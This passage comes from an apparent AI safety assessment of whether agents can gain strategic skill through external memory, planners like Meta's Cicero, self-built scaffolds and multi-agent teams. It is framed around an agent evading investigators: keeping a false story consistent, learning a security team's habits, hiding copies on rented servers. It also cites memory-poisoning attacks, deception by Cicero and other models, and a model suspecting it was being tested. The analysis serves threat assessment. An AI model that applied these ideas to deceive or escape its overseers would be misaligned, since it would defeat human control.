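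When a record grows too long for the input, the model condenses it and continues from the summary, which often keeps decisions but drops the reasons for them. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) complains that Claude Code would often undo an improvement that had taken some effort, because the summary didn't explain the reason for it.

Even when the right note reaches the input, the model has to give it the right weight. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay optimistic about notes, reports that the open model Kimi K2.5 always found a way to bring up a stray note about apples, while Claude ignored it.

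The losses from saving, retrieving and applying lessons multiply. If an agent saves 90% of its lessons, retrieves 80% of those and properly applies 70% of the ones it retrieves, it benefits from about 50% of its lessons. Saving every lesson would raise this only to 56%.

### A memo or a memory

Better software could reduce all of these losses. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue that external memory would still fall short of learning, because it changes the text in a model's input and not its weights or some other lasting learned state. They compare it to a diary, which helps its writer only when opened at the right page, whereas someone who has absorbed a lesson has it everywhere. However many notes an agent collects, it begins every session as the same model, which Xu and colleagues call a "frozen novice".

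They accept that a model can reason well about its notes and that an agent often does better with notes than without. They even think developers were right to choose notes, which people can inspect, correct and delete. So far, their argument resembles the complaint by Hendrycks and colleagues that long inputs are a contortion, and it matters just as little to investigators.

But Xu and colleagues also prove a theorem about performance. It concerns a field with k concepts and a rule that gives the right answer for each pair of them. In the shop, the concepts might be facts about a customer, such as a tight budget or a newly appointed buyer, and the rule might give the best opening offer when two of these facts are true together. The number of pairs is:

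N = k(k − 1)/2

The agent's store holds the right answers for n of these pairs. The agent gets all of those right by looking them up. For any other pair, the model has to work out the answer from the examples it retrieves, and it succeeds at most a share α of the time. Its accuracy over all pairs is therefore limited:

accuracy ≤ n/N + (1 − n/N) × α

To reach a target accuracy T that is higher than α, the store must hold at least this many examples:

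n ≥ N × (T − α)/(1 − α)

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If the model gets 60% of unseen pairs right and the target is 90% of all pairs, the agent needs at least 3,713 stored examples, or three quarters of the pairs. With 200 concepts it needs 14,925. The number grows with the square of the number of concepts because the agent is in effect memorising the table of pairs.

A system that learns the rule by adjusting its weights doesn't have to see most of the table. The number of examples it needs depends on how complicated the rule is, which the theorem measures with a number d. For 90% accuracy with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 260 examples if d is 10 and about 2,300 if d is 100. Both figures leave out a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify, so the advantage over 3,713 could disappear for the more complicated rule. The advantage is clearest when a simple rule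 connects many concepts. The learner must also be able to represent the right rule.

The key assumption is that α stays below the target whatever examples the model sees. If the model could work out the rule from a few dozen examples in its input, it could write the rule in its notes and apply it to every pair. Raising α from 60% to 80% cuts the requirement to 2,475 examples, and at 90% the bound vanishes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and add that longer inputs or better retrieval can also raise α. They expect the bound to matter most in specialised fields with conventions missing from the training data, such as medical protocols introduced after training.

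The paper does not test the theorem on leading models with equal computing budgets, and the experiments it cites have mixed results. In one, agents that stored their reflections in weights did better than agents that stored them as text, especially on new kinds of questions. In others, retrieval was particularly good at supplying facts, or models generalised about as well from examples in the input as from training on them.

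The theorem has mixed implications for strategic skills. Models have read a lot about bargaining and suspicion, so they may start with a high α for ordinary customers. The theorem also assumes that the rule stays the same, while people who resist an agent change their methods. An agent can correct a note about the security team's habits in seconds, but a model that had learned those habits in its weights might be slow to unlearn them. On the other hand, a team that invents an unusual procedure creates a convention that a model has never seen.

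### When notes help and when they get in the way

Two experiments from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether memory scaffolds work. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks would take a person from under five minutes to more than two hours. Each model attempted each task three times in the simple ReAct loop and three times in a version with a scratchpad. The model could save a note to the scratchpad at any step, and the scaffold included all its notes in the input on every later turn.

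On tasks longer than half an hour, the scratchpad didn't help any of the ten models. Khanal and colleagues scored each attempt by the weighted share of subtasks completed. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and a Mistral model's from 0.71 to 0.58, while the average loss was about 0.05. They count six models as worse off and four as unaffected, but they split three models with the same loss of 0.03 between the two groups. They attribute the losses to the steps used to save notes and the room a growing scratchpad takes up in the input.

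*AgentSpec* (2026) came to a much more favourable conclusion. Chen, Shen and colleagues built agents from interchangeable parts and tested them mainly on DeliveryBench, a simulation in which an agent earns money as a city courier by choosing orders, meeting deadlines and managing limited resources. With GPT-5 mini in a ReAct loop, replacing a basic memory with a structured one called MemoryBank raised average hourly profit from 8.54 to 30.67. With a scaffold that plans first and then acts, the same change raised profit from 6.18 to 26.78.

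The basic memory mostly returned raw observations, whereas MemoryBank also kept summaries of past experience and general insights about the city. Chen and colleagues conclude that scaffolds can compensate for weaker long-horizon reasoning, especially by keeping track of the task's state. Many of their agents' failures came from losing track of that state. In a household simulation, one agent put a pillow where it belonged, mistook it for the next pillow it had to move, and kept picking it up and putting it down.

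Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the baselines. Khanal and colleagues added notes to an agent that already had the full history of the task in its input, so the notes mostly repeated what it could already read. Chen and colleagues replaced a poor memory with a better organised one. The tasks differ too, since a courier's situation keeps changing, while a half-edited program remains on the disk for the agent to inspect. Notes seem to help when they preserve or organise something the agent would otherwise lose. When it wouldn't lose that information, their drawbacks seem to outweigh their benefits.

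*AgentSpec* also compares notes with learning directly. Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on DeliveryBench by rewarding it for profit. In one version of the training, the model also had to summarise its history every eight actions and work from the summary. They then tested each version in the same ReAct loop with different memories:

| Hourly profit | No extra training | Trained for profit | Trained for profit with summaries |
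|---|---|---|---|
| Basic memory | 0.00 | 5.62 | 5.83 |
| DynamicCheatsheet, lasting guidance for the agent | −2.89 | 5.02 | 8.27 |
| MemoryBank | 2.90 | 4.03 | 7.07 |
| OpenClaw, which keeps knowledge as reusable skills | 3.36 | 4.79 | 6.57 |

The best memory gave the untrained model 60% of the gain that ordinary training gave it. Combining memory with training helped only if the model had practised with summaries. Otherwise, the richer memories reduced its profit. A strong model with good notes did far better than this small model did with any training. But all the training happened before the test, in the same simulation, so the table compares notes with thorough preparation, which an agent facing an unfamiliar investigator wouldn't have.

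### Learning to play from someone else's notes

The disagreement about continual learning is partly about whether notes could ever be good enough. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asks readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one. He argues that no child would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. He thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements, and that notes capture little of this outside text-based work such as programming. He gave even odds that AI would be able to learn a job as well as a person does by 2032.

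The comparison is unfair to language models in one respect. The next student has never played, but a model can already negotiate to some extent, so its notes only have to adjust a skill it has. The notes are still likely to leave out knowledge that nobody has put into words, such as the sense Patel's video editors developed of what his audience likes, or a negotiator's sense of when a buyer is about to walk away.

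Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people learn at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, and that an AI could do the same through reinforcement learning. Current models are worse than people at judging their own results and need more examples, but he considered these differences of degree. He also thought that models usually failed at software tasks for reasons other than being unable to learn on the job. One *AI 2027* co-author expected human-like learning by the end of 2028, because AI would speed up the necessary research.

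People inside the leading companies were even more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought continual learning might be easier to solve than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. But in a later essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected gradual progress, with human-level continual learning perhaps five to ten years away.

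In the discussion of his March 2026 post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines training a language model on data with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its input. He predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

The model generates one token at a time, and for each token it passes the whole input through a fixed number of layers. Byrnes thinks there are too few layers to build up a chain of new concepts from nothing, such as matrices, then matrix multiplication, then eigenvectors. Writing notes doesn't help, he argues, because the model has to make sense of them from scratch at the next token. A human student with the same books would change while reading them, and after some weeks the sentences would no longer be gibberish. The argument resembles Yudkowsky's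 about agents with one day to read textbooks, except that the limit is one pass through the layers instead of one day.

One commenter replied that a model can write down what its last layers work out, so that its first layers can read it, and that reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations suited to how it reads. Byrnes answered that such explanations only add to the textbook. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this, but said that automating AI research may not require as much new understanding, because models have already learned the relevant fields in training. Nobody has run the experiment, and Byrnes warns against concluding from the post that language models can't reach superintelligence.

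The commenter's last point probably applies to strategy as well. An agent trying to outwit investigators rarely needs a concept as foreign to it as matrices would be to Byrnes's model, because bluffs, audits and divided loyalties all appear in the training data. The agent lacks knowledge of the particular people it is dealing with and a reliable sense of what their behaviour means. Notes can supply the knowledge, but Patel's objection is more serious for the sense, because the agent would have to put it into words before having it.

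Methods that change a model's weights might make both positions obsolete. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that such methods may be closer than people assume. A commenter on Byrnes's post gives the example of a Sakana AI system in which one network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of weight changes for another. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. It could still help an agent absorb a long file on an opponent, but the agent would then be relying on changed weights rather than external memory.

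### A year of running a vending machine

The original *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested whether a model with notes could stay effective over a long period of running a simulated business. Agents stocked a vending machine, set prices and paid daily fees. The better models of early 2025 made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in what Petersson calls "meltdown" loops. These failures had no clear connection to when the model's context window filled up, which suggests that lack of memory wasn't the main cause.

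Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the business harder and adds tools for taking notes and setting reminders. The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to earn as much as it can. Some suppliers overcharge or cheat, others go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, during which the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the scaffold trims the model's input to 69,000 tokens, roughly a thousandth of that output, so the agent can't reread the full record of its year.

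In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave these averages:

| Model | Money after one year | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |

The best model did this without any change to its weights, and the top models kept using their tools steadily all year. The breakdowns of 2025 were therefore not an inevitable result of relying on notes. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, four times as much as the best model earned. The leading score has risen by about $822 a month. At that pace, it would take almost five more years to reach the human estimate, though it would take less time if progress speeds up.

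Most of the shortfall probably comes from weak strategy rather than forgetting, since Andon Labs finds that the top models stand out by getting good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. A person who was learning would bargain better in the twelfth month than in the second, but the final balance doesn't show whether an agent did. Andon Labs also reports no runs without the notes, so it is unclear how much the notes contributed.

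Knowledge stored in a model's weights can also hurt its performance. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models available, came only twelfth on a vending-machine benchmark, according to the Chinese news report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026). It recalled details from the benchmark's own paper and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints were part of a test. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices, though its suspicion may not have been the cause.

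Agents have done worse with real customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but sold nothing. Three days with hardly any sales gave the agents little to learn from, so the results reflect their judgment at the start more than their memory.

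### Which parts of a strategy notes can carry

A long campaign against people's wishes involves a lot of record-keeping, which external memory handles well. An agent can record deadlines, passwords, payments and procedures that worked. It can also list what it has told each person, which might keep a false story more consistent than a human liar could from memory. It can then pass all these records to another agent.

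Notes are less dependable for learning an opponent's habits. A few entries are enough to show that a check happens every March, but not what makes a security team suspicious. The agent has to infer that from a handful of cases, using only the details it chose to record. A better model could infer more from the same notes, so this gap may shrink even if memory does not improve.

External memory is least able to replace learning when the agent needs to improve its own judgment. To write a useful note about misjudging someone, the agent has to realise its mistake, and people who have seen through the agent have good reason not to tell it. A wrong lesson may be worse than none. If the agent lost a contract over its price but writes "the buyer disliked our tone", every later session starts from that mistake.

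Opponents can also write to the agent's memory. Xu and colleagues cite an attack called MINJA, which planted instructions in agents' stored memories with a success rate of 98.2%, and the instructions kept working in later sessions. Without checks, if one message in a thousand leaves a false entry in memory, the chance of at least one false entry after 1,000 messages is about 63%. An investigator suspicious of an agent could give it a false date for the next inspection, and the agent would plan around that date until something made it doubt its notes.

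## Whether planners and tools can supply strategy

An agent can use notes to keep track of what has happened, but it still needs a way to work out what to do next. A planner is a program that does this by comparing possible courses of action. If a planner could take over an agent's strategy, the model's poor strategic skill would matter much less. The clearest historical case is Cicero, a system Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy.

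Each of the game's seven players commands a European power and tries to capture marked territories on the map called supply centres. Before every turn the players negotiate privately in pairs, and then they all move at once. One player's army can support another's attack, so players need allies, but their promises aren't binding. Winning takes planning, persuasion and a sense of when an ally is about to betray an agreement.

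### How Cicero's planner steered its messages

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how they joined a planner to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, small even for its time. They had records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of them with the players' messages. On each turn, Cicero worked like this:

1. An imitation model estimated how likely a human in each player's position would be to choose each set of orders, given the board and the conversation so far.
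2. The planner shifted these estimates towards the orders that would serve each player best.
3. It chose the orders for Cicero that did best against everyone else's predicted orders, with a slight preference for orders that matched what Cicero had told people.
4. It gave the language model an "intent", made up of Cicero's own planned orders and the orders it wanted from the player it was writing to. It considered only orders that this player was likely to accept.
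5. The language model wrote a message to fit the intent. Filters then threw out messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or gave too much of it away.

Cicero planned again every time it sent or received a message. In simplified form, the second step uses this formula:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here π(a) is the planner's estimate of the chance that a player will choose the orders a, τ(a) is the imitation model's estimate of the same chance, and Q(a) is how well the orders would turn out for that player. λ sets how much weight human habit gets, and ∝ means the planner scales the results to add up to 1. The planner repeats the calculation many times because each player's best orders depend on everyone else's.

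Suppose England has promised to retreat, and people who write such messages retreat 80% of the time. If attacking would be worth 0.1 more to England than retreating and λ is 0.1, the formula raises the predicted chance of an attack from 20% to about 40%. If λ is 0.03, the chance is about 88%. Cicero could therefore discount a tempting promise without detecting lies. In one example from the paper, England offers to leave the English Channel if Cicero, playing France, vacates two territories. Cicero pulls back its fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, because its planner calculates that vacating the territories would leave France too exposed.

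Cicero learned the values of Q from games against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. Without such a penalty, an earlier program that learned only from self-play was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several humans, because it hadn't learned what they expected of an ally.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league whose players did not know they were facing an AI. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game. The intents also improved its messages. Experts judged 93% of them consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% when the language model was given the board but no intent.

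### Winning without much persuasion

Cicero was less persuasive than its success suggested. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied 24 games between Cicero and people who knew that some of their opponents were AI. They asked each person for their planned orders before the negotiations, so they could see whether a message had changed anyone's mind. When trying to persuade a person, Cicero succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for human players.

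Cicero won 20 of the 24 Diplomacy games. That figure overstates its advantage over people, because copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. But Cicero also averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers.

In another 180 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play one another and varied whether they could send normal messages, only messages about moves, or random ones. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, though the uncertainty range included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. These games are weak evidence of how much talking to people helps, since copies of Cicero are hard to persuade. Skill only partly explains Cicero's low success rate with people. They suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages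 from other people, although Cicero seems to have broken its commitments less often than people did.

The planner supplied strategy, but it didn't make Cicero persuasive. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the planner considered only how a message would affect the current turn's moves, not how it would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Poor persuasion apparently held Cicero back very little, contrary to the weakest-link view, because good moves could make up for it in Diplomacy.

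The planner also did more than copy its human examples. According to an expert player quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Meta's Diplodocus, which plays without messages, repeatedly found strategies that experienced players would usually avoid. For instance, it built up Germany as a naval power, though Germany is traditionally an army power.

Diplomacy suits a separate planner unusually well. Its rules fix which moves are legal and what happens when they collide, so a program can try out plans without the other players seeing them. The number of supply centres shows who is ahead, and there are always the same seven powers. An intent is also a nearly ideal way to pass a plan to the language model, which only has to put a short list of orders into words. Even so, Bakhtin and colleagues had to train the language model for this, using human games in which they labelled each message with the orders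 it implied, instead of attaching a planner to an ordinary chatbot.

The imitation model is the part of Cicero most relevant to strategic skills, because it predicted what people would do. Cicero shows that an agent can get such predictions from outside its language model if the component that makes them was trained on records of thousands of people facing the same choice. An AI agent hiding copies of itself on rented servers has no record of past investigations comparable to the 125,261 Diplomacy games in Cicero's training data.

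### General models at the same game

By 2025, general models could play Diplomacy without a planner or special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a scaffold that describes the board in text, lists every legal move and keeps a private diary for the model. It also finds the nearest enemies and uncaptured supply centres for each unit, so the model has less map-reading to do but still chooses the moves.

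Duffy and colleagues had various models play France in 20 games of Diplomacy each, against six copies of a small model called Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, though between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were still invalid. OpenAI's o3 did clearly better than the open model Kimi K2 when players couldn't send messages, but its lead was not statistically significant when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 became reluctant to attack players it had befriended.

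Small models often left their units where they were. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompts to discourage this, telling models that "nearly every hold is a wasted turn". With the final version, Devstral-Small won nine games in ten, up from three. No planner was involved, and the model didn't work out the better strategy by itself, because someone who understood the game had noticed the problem and written a remedy into the prompts.

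These scores can't be compared with Cicero's, because the opponents were weak models instead of experienced people. But newer models seem to reason about opponents in ways that Cicero's language model couldn't. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. Without being told to deceive, the models signalled intentions they didn't mean to follow and reasoned about what their adversaries believed. This is evidence that the models attempt strategy, but it doesn't show that their strategy would beat a competent human's.

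### Writing the problem down for a solver

Researchers have also paired language models with planners that aren't designed for any particular game. In LLM+P, which Bo Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model translates a request into a formal planning language. A classical planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the model translates the result back into English. The planner needs descriptions of the objects involved, their starting state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every available action. A person writes the action descriptions beforehand.

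Suppose the agent that runs the stationery shop has to deliver to six schools with one van. The actions are loading, driving and unloading, and their effects are obvious, so a planner can find a route that the model would have missed. In the negotiation with the schools' buyer, one action might be "offer a 5% discount". Its effect depends on what the buyer thinks of the shop, which the agent is bad at judging. If the agent wrongly writes down that a discount makes the buyer sign, the planner will return a plan that is logically correct but doesn't suit the real buyer.

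Subbarao Kambhampati, a researcher on automated planning, argued in 2024 that language models can't reliably plan or check their own plans, but are good at suggesting them. In his LLM-Modulo framework, the model proposes a plan, outside verifiers look for faults, and the model tries again with their criticisms in its input. The model doesn't have to be right the first time, but the verifiers need an accurate account of what counts as a working plan.

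How much a verifier helps depends on how many bad plans get past it. If a share p of the model's plans would work, and the verifier approves every good plan and a share f of the bad ones, the share of approved plans that work is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If 20% of an agent's plans would work, a perfect verifier lets it keep trying until it finds one that does. If the verifier approves 5% of bad plans, 83% of the plans it approves will work. If it approves 30% of them, only 45% will. A software test suite may be close to a perfect verifier. To check a cover story meant to satisfy a suspicious investigator, the agent would need a verifier that can already predict how investigators would respond, and an agent with such a verifier would already have most of the strategic skill it needs.

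### Why agents break down on longer tasks

Most planning scaffolds today don't use a formal planner. They prompt the model to make a plan and check its own progress, so they need no description of the problem, but they also add no outside knowledge of it. The experiment in *AgentSynth* in which such a scaffold, Agent S3, about doubled weaker models' success on the easiest computer tasks gives an idea of how far this goes. A task at level 1 is a single short job on a desktop computer, and a task at level 6 strings six of them together. This is how GPT-5.1 did with Agent S3, next to what one would expect if it had an independent 62% chance at each job:

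| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 62% | 32% | 20% | 22% | 16% | 14% |
| Expected from level 1 alone | 62% | 38% | 24% | 15% | 9% | 6% |

The agent does slightly worse than expected at levels 2 and 3, but better from level 4 onwards. The table therefore gives little evidence that the agent fails long tasks because it can't plan them. The researchers found that models without the scaffold often misplaced mouse clicks, misread screenshots and repeated actions that had just failed. A planner can do little for an agent that keeps clicking in the wrong place. People completed 70% of a sample of level 6 tasks.

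Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, put more of the blame on planning. They collected over 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude agents at tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, lengthening the tasks by inserting steps or joining several together. A language model then sorted the failures into seven overlapping types. As tasks got longer, planning errors and memory failures came to dominate. For example, one agent moving a database deleted the backup before it finished copying the data.

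Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone won't be enough and that agents need better methods for planning and memory. Their data show where agents fail, but they didn't test whether adding a planner would fix the failures. Some apparent planning errors begin when the agent forgets a constraint, which better records might prevent. The agents they tested are also no longer the best. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, found that the scaffold is often what limits an agent, but it still lists separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's as an open problem.

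### Games nobody has explained

A planner built for one game shows little about strategy in general. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test because it puts agents into games they have never seen. The player gets a grid of coloured squares and a few controls but no instructions, and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score squares the ratio of the human baseline's action count to the agent's, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit.

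When the benchmark came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also describes researchers building scaffolds after seeing only three of the games. One scaffold took Claude Opus 4.6 from nothing to 97.1% on a version of another game and left it at zero on a third. Later tests with newer models gave much higher scores:

| Model and games | Simple scaffold | Richer scaffold | What the richer scaffold added |
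|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, version of game TR87 | 0.0% | 97.1% | Handmade strategy |
| Claude Opus 4.6, game BP35 | 0.0% | 0.0% | The same handmade strategy |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | Retained reasoning and condensed history |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 public games | 13.3% | 85.1% | NVIDIA's scaffold, with memory and a written method |
| GPT-6 Astra, 55 semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% | Retained reasoning and condensed history |

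The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that handmade strategy carries over unpredictably to unseen games. The paper takes them as clear evidence that engineered scaffolds don't carry over to such games, but it also reports that neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with.

The results for Sol and Astra are more informative about whether the skill comes from the model or the scaffold. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that the official scaffold left out two features that the company normally uses. One keeps the model's private reasoning between calls, and the other condenses a long history. Neither contains any advice about games, so much of what looked like poor strategy resulted from the scaffold discarding the model's earlier reasoning. NVIDIA's scaffold, described in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), also made Sol state a prediction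 with every batch of actions, so that each batch tested a prediction.

The way a game is presented also affects how well a model plays it. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level of five similar games written as short strings of text. The text games weren't exact copies, since some of the original puzzles are spatial.

Astra's score is the strongest evidence that a model can now supply its own strategy for an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although the organisation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

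Results on other games are less impressive. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark*, models play a complicated card game up to 30 times, with access to the rulebook and encouragement to take notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored far below an expert's 20 points out of 21 and hardly improved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 worked out the hidden rules of a familiar kind of puzzle before its first move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The benchmark's creator thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though the test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

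### Whose strategy it is

ARC-AGI-3 excludes specialised scaffolds from its official leaderboard so that scores measure the model, not the human intelligence that went into designing the scaffold. It illustrates the problem with a published scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

The same question came up in 2025 with Pokémon games. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had earned only three of the eight badges in the companion game *Pokémon Red*. But Gemini's scaffold, built by an independent developer, included a text map and helpers for finding paths and solving boulder puzzles. Claude's scaffold was much simpler, so the two runs didn't show which model was the better player. OpenAI reports that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, but the win alone doesn't show how much its scaffold helped.

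A safety assessment can fairly count strategic insight that comes from a scaffold's designer, because an agent can download a published scaffold that contains a good strategy, and the people it acts against face the same strategy whoever thought of it. If nobody has published a suitable scaffold, the agent would have to design its own.

### Scaffolds that models build for themselves

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested whether models can write and improve their own scaffolds. They gave each model a general coding agent and had it write a complete scaffold for ARC-AGI-3. Twice, the model played five development games through its scaffold, studied the records and revised the code. No human edited the code or gave advice between rounds. The researchers tested every version of the scaffold on 20 games that the model hadn't learned from.

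The 27 original scaffolds and their revisions ranged from useless to nearly perfect, so some models can build a very good scaffold without a human designer. Improving a scaffold was harder. Two rounds of revision raised the average score by 8.4 points on the development games but by only 2.8 on the other games (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4), where 15 of the 27 scaffolds got better and 12 got worse. In repeated tests, one scaffold gained about 31 points and another lost about 17.

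No model ever chose to keep its current version. If each had deployed the version that did best on the development games, the average gain on the other games would have been 4.5 points. Knowing when to leave a working plan alone is also a strategic skill, and this simple rule could have supplied some of it. Two revisions are not many, though, and Lehmann and Vahdati cite other work in which improvements did carry over after 20 to 40 rounds with strict rules for accepting a change.

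Models seem to do better when they adapt to the game they are playing. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear benefits on ARC-AGI-3 when agents revise their memory, skills and tools as they play. When ARC Prize ran Astra in a scaffold that could execute code, it wrote new tools for every game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and then a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

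One model's tools may be of little use to another. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a GLM model with expert guidance solved 98% of a long series of visual puzzles and stored its programs and notes. A weaker Qwen model got no measurable benefit from them on new puzzles built from the same elements. Without extra training, Qwen solved 18 of 100 new puzzles in the scaffold and 31 in a simple loop with no memory. After training on an expert's corrections, it solved 47 to 52. However, GPT-5.4-mini benefited from the theory-of-mind scaffolds that stronger models wrote for it.

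Astra could check its model of the guards because they followed fixed rules and a wrong guess wasted only a few moves. An agent could write a similar program to predict a security team. But the team might notice any test of that program and could then change its patrols.

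## Whether teams of agents can do what one agent cannot

An agent that can't predict what a security team will do could ask other agents. They might vote on an answer, check one another's reasoning or split up the work. Whether the group gains a skill its members lack depends mostly on how often they make the same mistakes and whether there is a way to identify a correct answer when one of them finds it.

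### Voting and checking

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three agents are right or exactly two of them are:

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Majority voting improves on the judgment of individual agents if each is right more than half the time, and worsens it if each is right less than half the time. When three agents choose between two answers and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time if each agent is right 70% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Adding voters strengthens the effect. With 101 agents, the majority is almost always right in the first case and right about 2% of the time in the second.

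When a question has many possible answers, voting can work even if most agents are wrong, because their wrong votes may scatter. If each agent in a large group has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and at most a 10% chance of giving any particular wrong one, the most popular answer is almost certainly right, provided the agents err independently. If they all make the same errors, 101 votes are no more accurate than one. Agents running on the same model have had the same training, and Chen found that even models from different providers often fail on the same problems.

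With a reliable verifier, the group needs only one member to find the right answer. The chance that at least one of n independent tries succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem, fifty independent tries will produce at least one correct answer more than 99% of the time. The group still has to identify that answer, so checking answers strengthens a group of weak agents far more than adding agents alone. But if the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones, the first answer it approves is right only 69% of the time, however many tries the group makes.

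Repeated tries also help only if each has a real chance of success, so they can't make up for a skill the model never shows. A model with a 10% success rate may solve any given problem one time in ten, in which case fifty tries help a great deal. But it may instead solve the same tenth of the problems every time and never solve the rest, and then fifty tries still solve only a tenth.

### The same model in five arrangements

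This arithmetic leaves out the effort that agents spend on working together. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured its effects in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, keeping the tools, the prompts and the total computation the same whether one agent or several did the work. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

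- In an independent team, agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator divides the work among the agents and combines what they return.
- In a decentralized team, the agents debate with one another over several rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also message one another directly.

The results varied far more by task than by arrangement. The table compares two kinds of team with a single agent:

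| Tasks | Success of one agent | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

The changes are relative, so a gain of 81% on financial analysis means a rise from 35% to 63%. On crafting, all four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Averaged over all tasks, teams made almost no difference.

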